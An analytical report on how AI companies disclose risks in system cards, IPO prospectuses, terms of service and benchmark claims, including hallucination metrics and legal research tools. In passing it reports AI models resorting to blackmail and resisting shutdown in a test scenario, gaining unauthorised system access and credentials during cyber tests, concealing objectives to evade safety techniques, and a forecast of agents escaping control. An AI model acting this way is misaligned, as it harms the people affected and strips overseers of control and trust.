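In theory, companies should disclose more to readers who are likely to notice an omission, such as professional buyers. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM (95 out of 100), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which seems to support this. However, every business-focused company in that index prepared its own report, and companies that do so score considerably higher. For six of the others, the researchers had to find the information themselves. In the agent index, by contrast, safety fields were empty more often for business agents (63%) than for chat agents (43%). Both indices would probably miss anything a large customer learns in private, for example through the FactSheet, a questionnaire that a coalition of US public agencies asks vendors to complete.

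### Late and missing cards

A system card is most useful before people start to rely on a product. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, without a card. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card was still missing. They noted that Google had pledged at the White House to publish reports on the safety evaluations and significant limitations of major new models, and had made similar promises to the G7 countries and at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It published a short card later that month.

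Nolan and Kahn also mention that OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research model weeks after launch, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. The experts they quote blame competition. This is plausible in Google's case, because Google said it had finished the testing and only had to publish the results. Slow internal approval could explain a delay of a few weeks equally well, but in either case Google was unwilling to hold the launch until the card was ready.

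Publishing on time has since become more common among the leading developers. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish a transparency report no later than release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, June 2026) describes system cards and similar reports as documents that now appear when a model comes out. But *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looks at 14 popular image and video generators and finds no public card for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The researchers caution that a company may have safeguards it has not documented.

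### From test results to conclusions

Critics say that even when developers publish test results on time, they often declare the model safe enough to release without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them in its "high" risk category. It then reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and OpenAI observed that it was approaching the highest score the fourth could measure. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that the model had not reached the high category, and did not specify what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. The conclusion may well have been right, since answering questions about biology is different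 from guiding a beginner through laboratory work, but OpenAI did not make that argument in enough detail for a reader to check it.

The way developers run a test also affects the result. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, but later got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts the model had therefore cannot tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a strict test.

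Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see where an outsider can follow the reasoning from a test to the decision to release. In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a dangerous level of ability with weapons of mass destruction, so it was releasing the model with stricter protections. Meta reported the risks of its Muse Spark model both before and after it added safeguards. Readers of these two documents can see how the evidence affected the decision. In the card for GPT-4o, OpenAI condensed its results into labels such as "medium", which readers may remember without the tests behind them. Samadi interpreted the documents alone and did not score them, but they are public, so others can check the interpretation.

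A company can disclose bad results and still play them down. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's card for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed in the card that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. Anthropic also disclosed that protection against prompt injection and the handling of self-harm had worsened. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that these results appear quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and calls this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

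Simula's researchers add that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal test methods, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They also criticise a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Their comparison with other companies partly favours Anthropic. They found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and found that OpenAI and Google disclosed less than Anthropic about how their models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. Anthropic had, however, stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Simula based these findings on the companies' documents and did not test the models.

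One answer companies give to such criticism is security. The pledge that Google and others made in Seoul lets a company withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Security is a good reason to keep test questions about weapons secret, but a weaker reason for not explaining how the company interpreted the answers. Wang and colleagues similarly note that too much openness about how model weights are protected could help thieves. But for each of their three questions, at least one company had published something, so the others could probably have disclosed more without danger.

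Another explanation is that reporting takes time. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index said its team was too busy to prepare a report. This may be true of a small company, but a company that has already run the tests needs only a few more paragraphs to explain its conclusions.

The best answer is that the methods are immature. OpenAI warned in the o1 card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more ability. That was candid, and it may explain why companies avoid committing to exact thresholds. But if the tests can only underestimate a danger, a good result is weak evidence that the danger is absent. Immature methods therefore justify a cautious conclusion, such as Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4, better than a reassuring one.

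### Where the studies agree and differ

Researchers using different methods and documents have found that companies give more detail about abilities than about limitations, and that outsiders often cannot check the tests. These findings are not completely independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House scoring and the transparency index, and the scoring borrowed its method from the index. But other teams produced the agent index, Simula's comparison and the study by Chae and colleagues, so one group's habits probably do not explain the agreement.

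The rankings are less reliable. OpenAI came first of 16 companies in the scoring based on the White House commitments, but second to last in the 2025 transparency index among the six companies scored in every edition. The scores are about a year apart, but the difference in what they cover matters more. A third of the transparency index concerns the data, computing and other resources behind a model, and OpenAI earned at most three of those 34 points. The White House scoring hardly covers these subjects and gives credit for practices such as testing programmes and sharing information with other companies, where OpenAI does well. Which ranking is more useful could depend on whether a reader cares more about copyright or dangerous abilities.

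Values have even more influence on the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which combines six subjects and puts Anthropic first with a C+. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. No company scored higher on that subject. If the panel had thought human extinction too remote to grade, it would have left out existential safety, and the averages would have risen.

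The reviewers also decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute publishes only their average grades, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. The transparency index researchers, by contrast, report that their two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the initial scores.

The panel concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public in ways that do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Comparing a company's words with its lobbying is a better test of sincerity than counting the pages of its system cards. But deciding whether the two conflict requires a view of which laws would make AI safer, and the institute campaigns on that question. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific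 agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Two of the index's ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it took part in the institute's own survey. A company that refuses to sign because it disagrees with the proposed ban could still report every fault it knows of.

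## What one firm tells customers, the public and investors

Comparing several documents from one company largely rules out ignorance as the reason for an omission. Anthropic is a good case because it addressed almost every kind of reader within eight weeks in 2026. It launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a system card on September 1, and filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on October 26.

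### Anthropic's documents side by side

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra restrictions on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for selected users. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports the sales claims. Anthropic described an earlier version of the safeguards in its June launch post for Fable 5. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, records what Anthropic's October 2025 consumer terms say about false answers.

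The prospectus is 335 pages long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) include some of the plainest passages.

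| Subject | To customers and the public | To investors, in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| False output | Consumer terms: answers "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" | The spread of dangerous misinformation, in Ortutay's summary |
| Unexpected behaviour | September launch: the model "sets a new standard" for "long-running problem-solving tasks" | AI may "behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as Deccan Chronicle quotes it |
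| Safeguards | June launch post: "robust enough for a general release". September system card: they "prevent it from performing certain tasks" | They "are incomplete" and "may fail to operate as intended", as ABC News quotes it |
| Limits of understanding | Transparency Hub: safeguards "proportional to the identified risks" | The ability to measure how well models' aims match the intended ones "may decline", as Nolan quotes it |

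The widest gap concerns safeguards. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This is compatible with the June post, since Anthropic decides how robust its safeguards need to be. But in the system card's opening summary, Anthropic wrote that safeguards "prevent" certain tasks, which gave business customers who read it a stronger assurance than investors got eight weeks later. This falls well short of deception, because a summary naturally describes what a safeguard is for, and Anthropic's system cards usually report test results further on. Ignorance is still a poor explanation, since Anthropic almost certainly knew in September that people sometimes got round its safeguards.

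Anthropic addresses hallucination more directly in its consumer terms than in its prospectus. In the terms, it warns that false answers can look right "because of their level of detail or specificity". Press accounts of the prospectus focus instead on weapons and rogue systems. Chakravorti looked in the prospectus for harms to ordinary people and found one passing mention of overreliance on AI, but no mention of the loss of skills that may follow.

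Anthropic seems to be most direct with each group of readers about the harm that group could sue over. A consumer might sue over a false answer, and a shareholder over a disaster that makes the share price fall sharply. But these are also the harms each group most needs to know about, so the comparison doesn't show whether legal caution or helpfulness explains the pattern. Either way, a customer who wants a full account has to read documents written for other readers.

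Anthropic also gave investors a less reassuring account of how well it understands its models than it gave the public. Its Transparency Hub, which explains its safety commitments to the public, describes a policy of matching safeguards to "identified risks", which works only if Anthropic can identify those risks. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Ortutay quotes a further warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

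Anthropic's prospectus is sometimes less informative than what the firm tells the public. It disclosed that AI models, including Anthropic's own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) notes that this passage names no model, incident or test. Anthropic had given those details in May 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Its testers had given the model a role at a fictional company and let it discover that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. They designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and in one version it resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. An investor who read only the prospectus could not tell whether a model had threatened a real person, so vague wording can exaggerate a fault as well as play it down.

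### Frank or muted?

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning", and the real incidents it describes support this. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

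The firm also acknowledged that commercial goals and competitive pressure influence its safety decisions, and that AI abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document the opposite way. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mowshowitz also complains that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

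The sentence about risks to humanity gives no probability and begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic states the benefits as its own belief: "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform" every part of the world economy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more direct about the risks in public. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and warned in September 2026 that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents in seizing the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away.

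Anthropic has a defence, because a chief executive's estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can verify, and a company might have to justify such a figure in court. But investors would surely still want to know about the estimate.

The two readings are compatible because they rest on different passages. Anthropic wrote indirectly about the end of the world but directly about incidents and present abilities. For example, it stated that its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop dangerous weapons.

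### Warnings as legal protection

Listing a risk protects a company from lawsuits over omissions. It can also protect the company's optimistic statements, because under a doctrine US courts call "bespeaks caution", a specific warning can defeat a claim that a forecast misled investors. Congress passed a similar protection in 1995 but excluded IPOs, so a company going public depends on the older doctrine. Because specific warnings give more legal protection under that doctrine, and the Securities and Exchange Commission discourages generic ones, even a detailed risk factor may reflect good legal advice more than frankness.

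The length of a company's risk list is an even weaker sign. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, who notes that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. In Mills's comparison of technology companies, the second-longest list after Anthropic's came from Quantinuum, at 50,400 words, though few people fear that its quantum computers will cause human extinction. Meta's list was only 15,600 words, but it went public in 2012, and corporate filings have grown longer and more repetitive since then. Anthropic's list is long even by current standards, at 93 pages compared with SpaceX's 38.

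SpaceX also owns the developer of the chatbot Grok, and its prospectus, filed earlier in 2026, presents Grok's lack of restraint as both a feature and a risk in the same passage. SpaceX says Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes give users "greater flexibility and control", then warns that they increase the risk of explicit content, misinformation and, in a phrase quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". The word "potential" understates the problem, because Grok had produced sexualised images of real people in large numbers around the start of 2026, and regulators had opened investigations. The harms SpaceX names include damage to its reputation and a backlash from users or advertisers, which would harm SpaceX rather than the people in the pictures.

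Annual reports show more broadly how companies write about AI risk. For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify mentions of AI in 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain. Most of these companies do not develop AI models, so the study is better evidence about annual reports than about AI firms. The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what the researchers call substantive disclosure, which describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

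One of their examples is "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", which names a subject without explaining how the problem would arise or what the company is doing about it. A substantive statement would be that the company had spent £5 million to make three high-risk systems comply with European law by a certain date. Only about 11% of the reports that mentioned a risk used pure boilerplate, which could appear unchanged in any report. Most fell between boilerplate and substantive disclosure. Anthropic's account of the model that found a password is far more specific than that.

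Companies wrote about their own use of AI in more detail than about its risks. Among the 2025 reports, 33.8% of those that discussed use were substantive, compared with 10.4% of those that discussed risk. This resembles the imbalance between abilities and limitations in system cards. The difference in the reports may have an innocent explanation, since a company knows more about software it has installed than about what might go wrong. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that fear of liability could make companies vague, but so could inexperience with managing AI or the conventions of annual reports. Their data cannot distinguish these causes.

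The researchers' main caution is that "Disclosure is not exposure". A company that gives detailed warnings may face more danger than others, or it may only face more scrutiny or have better investor relations. Market rules also seem to matter. Among the 2025 reports, 57.8% of those from London's main market mentioned AI risk, against 6.4% of those from AIM, a junior market with lighter requirements, although AIM companies are also smaller. After checking by hand, the researchers found only four reports from the whole period that described actual incidents caused by AI. They attribute this to companies reporting incidents elsewhere, rather than to incidents being rare.

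The figures for substance are approximate because the line between a moderate and a substantive warning is a matter of judgement, and a single person produced the original labels for the test sample. In that sample, the language model found 97% of the risk mentions, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were risks.

### Terms and whitepapers from OpenAI and Microsoft

A manager choosing software is unlikely to read a prospectus. OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a "sole source of truth". *A practical guide to building agents*, a whitepaper OpenAI published in 2025 for companies that want to build AI agents, first explains what agents are, when they are useful and how to design them. It covers most of what can go wrong in the last chapter before the conclusion, as advice on adding guardrails and deciding when a person should take over. Buyers therefore learn about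 faults mainly as problems for their own engineers to handle. This helps the engineers but gives a manager little idea of how often the faults occur.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through Azure OpenAI and describes the models in a document it calls a transparency note. The limitations have their own heading, after the sections on abilities and intended uses. Microsoft warns there that the models can fabricate plausible content and can misrepresent even a trusted source they are drawing on. It gives no rate for these errors, but recommends testing and human review.

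The missing rate matters more than the order of the sections, which proves little because a reader has to know what a product does before learning where it fails. Microsoft could publish results for some typical tasks, even if the rate depends on the customer's questions and data.

Microsoft was blunter with consumers. In its 2025 terms for the consumer version of its assistant Copilot, it wrote that the product was "for entertainment purposes only" and that people should not rely on it for important advice. The terms did not cover the version it sells to companies for office work.

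If firms disclose more to readers who are likely to notice an omission, professional buyers should get better information than consumers. Microsoft's documents partly fit this prediction. The note for businesses explains how the fault arises, while the consumer terms contain a disclaimer broad enough to suit almost any product. That disclaimer protects Microsoft well but doesn't help users tell a risky question from a safe one.

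### Danger as advertising

Firms also publicise some dangers prominently, not just in the small print. In an early example, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Newspapers presented GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in responsible release and published larger versions in stages. Two graduate students built their own copy of the full model before OpenAI released it in November, when the company reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

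The publicity was useful to OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. But the timing does not show that OpenAI planned the publicity. The lack of misuse does not show that the caution was insincere either, because nobody could have known beforehand how people would use the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, mainly so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June the company launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary on the launch, says the release followed "months of headlines that teased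 a large language model with extraordinary capabilities". Anthropic also announced that the new model outscored rivals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark, so the public heard about the model's danger and its advantages over competitors at the same time.

The State of AI argues that existential risk was for years "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its competitors. Ortutay similarly writes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Like Serazio's argument, these observations concern the effect of the warnings and do not establish why Anthropic makes them.

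There are good reasons to think the danger was real. A blog post, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), argues that Glasswing was closer to managed access for a sensitive technology than to marketing. It cites Anthropic's report that about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Although the figure is Anthropic's own, the partners and the software's maintainers can check the individual flaws.

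The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. Still, this is much stronger evidence than anyone had about GPT-2.

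A government's confirmation rebuts the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, but it does not explain why Anthropic publicised the danger so widely. It also makes the warning a better advertisement. Anthropic's restrictions on its own product are better evidence of its motives, because a firm that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning without them. In the June launch post, Anthropic admitted that Fable's safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests. Fable also passed riskier questions to weaker models, so customers sometimes got worse answers than they had paid for.

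Talking about danger also carries legal risk. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic lists its own candour among the risks to investors, because its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Calling such talk "unusually cheap" therefore seems too strong, at least for a company that acts on its warnings.

### The launches of September 2026

Three months later Anthropic relaxed the safeguards and advertised the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "improved our safeguards", meaning that users would trigger them less often. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, said users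 wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions.

Fewer interventions are an improvement only if the safeguards still stop the dangerous requests. Suppose they used to intervene 1,000 times, in 960 harmless cases and 40 dangerous ones. An 85% cut leaves 150 interventions. If Anthropic had removed only false alarms, the safeguards would still stop all 40 dangerous requests. If it had made them less sensitive across the board, they might stop only six and miss the other 34. The advertised figure would be the same in both cases, so a buyer would also need to know what share of dangerous requests the safeguards still catch. ITPro describes the 60% figure as a reduction in false positives, which is a more reassuring claim than a reduction in interventions.

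Anthropic had announced in June that it aimed to reduce false alarms after the launch, so it did not invent the change at the last moment to please investors. But the complaints show that it had a commercial reason to make the change quickly.

OpenAI sounded more cautious that week. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its own safety rules. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's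 task, a warning unlikely to appeal to customers.

Two days later OpenAI released the model with a much grander slogan, recorded in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), written for the public, calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" in its first sentence and gives the Critical rating in its second. The technical system card (OpenAI, 2026) opens with the same two sentences, so in this respect, at least, the public account was no softer than the one for specialists. The pairing also works well as advertising, because the Critical rating supports the claim about capability.

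OpenAI had explained its reasons for publicity on August 7, when it first concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that transparency with the public and with safety and security specialists is important. An early warning gives defenders time to prepare. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further in an essay published around the launch, predicting AI agents that escape human control and "pay their own bills for the compute they run on". That forecast is much less useful to defenders, and it is also a striking description of how valuable such agents might be.

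Both firms were preparing to sell shares, so they had to look valuable to investors and careful to regulators, as in the theory of a firm with several audiences. Anthropic, which Axios expected to publish its prospectus within weeks, advertised convenience, while OpenAI, at an earlier stage, stressed caution. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they publicised danger mainly to impress investors, since the firm closest to its IPO should then have publicised it more. Two launches are too few to refute the marketing explanation, and Anthropic had already had months of headlines about how dangerous its model was. Anthropic may also have had a more ordinary reason to advertise convenience, since investors care about customers who leave and Mowshowitz reports that its quarterly revenue growth had slowed to "only" 45%.

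## Vendor claims tested independently: hallucination and robustness

In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch post for the model of that name, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put the model's rate at 51%. Both figures can be right, because the companies asked different questions and divided by different totals.

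### How the measure changes the rate

Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions. It answers 600 correctly and 240 wrongly, and abstains on the other 160. Its hallucination rate is 24% if the denominator is all 1,000 questions, 28.6% if it is the 840 questions the model answered, and 60% if it is the 400 questions the model did not answer correctly.

A customer can use the 24% to estimate how many false answers to expect from a batch of similar questions, and the 28.6% to judge how far to trust an answer on the screen. The 60% describes what the model does when it doesn't know. This rate can look alarming even for a very good model. A model that answered 980 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, without abstaining, would have a rate of 100%.

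Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the last measure and counts partly correct answers together with abstentions. GPT-6 Astra's 51% therefore doesn't mean that half its answers are false.

Accuracy alone can mislead in the other direction. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of questions correctly. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, which works out to about 49 and 39 false answers per 100 questions.

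### Publishing the best result

Test scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed around its true score with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the developer runs the test five times and publishes the best result. The highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the published result will overstate the true score by about 3.5 points on average. With ten runs, the average overstatement is 4.6 points. A rival that tested an identical model once would tend to look worse, even though both firms had published real results.

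*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means users should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

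Some of that gain could be real, since choosing the best of ten different versions is ordinary product development. But the researchers also submitted several versions to the actual website and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the models were identical. A developer can remove the effect of luck by retesting the chosen version and publishing only the second score.

OpenAI changed several results in its GPT-6 Astra post within hours of the launch. Forlini compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI replied that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and test run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates.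 Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark work at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are not unusual.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They told Forlini that developers can quickly re-run tests under different conditions and that this is "better for their marketing". They also complained that OpenAI's system card does not give the number of items in the hallucination test. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance if the test had 200 items, which would mean about eight false answers versus four, but not if it had 5,000, which would mean 210 versus 100.

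Not all of the changes favored OpenAI. It raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test, and it doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which made the new model's improvement look smaller. It also cut the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. The changes look more like the result of haste than of a plan, though OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry.

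The post's small print is better evidence of selection, because OpenAI states there that each score is the highest the model reached at any level of effort. Effort affects scores, so this isn't the same as picking the luckiest of five equal runs, but luck still plays some part. OpenAI at least disclosed the practice. Similarly, the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI corrected some health scores on September 22 after finding an error in the test's configuration. The changes to the launch post, by contrast, came to light because a journalist looked at archived copies.

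### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

In 2023 and 2024, sellers of legal research software made unusually bold claims about hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw, claimed that the company's method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

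The method was retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the question. This is sensible because a model given the text of a judgment has less need to rely on what it learned in training. The method can still fail if the search returns the wrong case or the model misreads the judgment.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that the vendors had published no evidence for these claims. The researchers tested three of the products on 202 legal questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they could not later choose questions to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good tool should correct. The researchers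 scored every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Another person rescored a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with 85.4% of them.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
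| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI usually gave no complete answer. When it did give one, it was wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI. With about 200 questions, chance alone could move the 17% figures by about five percentage points in either direction, which is far too little to support the vendors' advertising.

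Some errors were ones no lawyer would make. Westlaw's tool reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it attributed a real case to him.

LexisNexis could describe that answer as hallucination-free because the link led to a real case. When it released a new version of the tool, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On this reading, the original claim covered only the links, not whether the answer was right. The more natural reading of the advertisement is that the tool doesn't make things up, though a careful lawyer might have noticed the words "linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters used the word "hallucination" inconsistently.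 One of its executives seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

Thomson Reuters also refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, and granted it only after they had published their first results. It may have had other reasons, but a company confident that hallucinations were "nearly zero" would have had little reason to worry about what the test would find.

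The tools were most accurate on the questions with false assumptions and did worse on those that resembled a lawyer's ordinary work. This weakens the vendors' otherwise fair objection that some questions were designed to trick them. Westlaw could more plausibly point to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, because a longer answer has more room for at least one error.

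The study also supports part of what the vendors claimed. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered from memory. But that comparison probably favours the products, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", and a model told not to hedge will guess more.

These results are now out of date, and LexisNexis had replaced the tested version before the paper was finished. Artificial Analysis now runs a stricter legal test, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Work that meets every other requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. The test compares AI agents doing legal work, so it cannot show whether the claims LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made have since become true. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, supplied the tasks and helped design the current version. It also has an interest in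 how lawyers see these models, and its head of applied research praises GPT-6 Astra's legal work in OpenAI's launch post.

### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis tests general factual knowledge in subjects such as business, health, law and software engineering. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis introduced that version in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy, so the September and November figures come from different sets of questions.

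| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 92% | Before October |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 51% | Before October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | Current |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | Current |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Roughly 70% (calculated from its other scores) | Current |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | Current |
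| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | Current |

OpenAI's 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra seems to measure something much narrower than the rate of false facts. In the same post, OpenAI writes that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities and the means available to it. The published rates, 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra, differ by a factor of 2.9, and OpenAI lists them under alignment. A model that never claims to have sent an email it cannot send may still get a historical date wrong. The word "hallucination" could lead customers to badly misread 4.2% as the rate of false facts.

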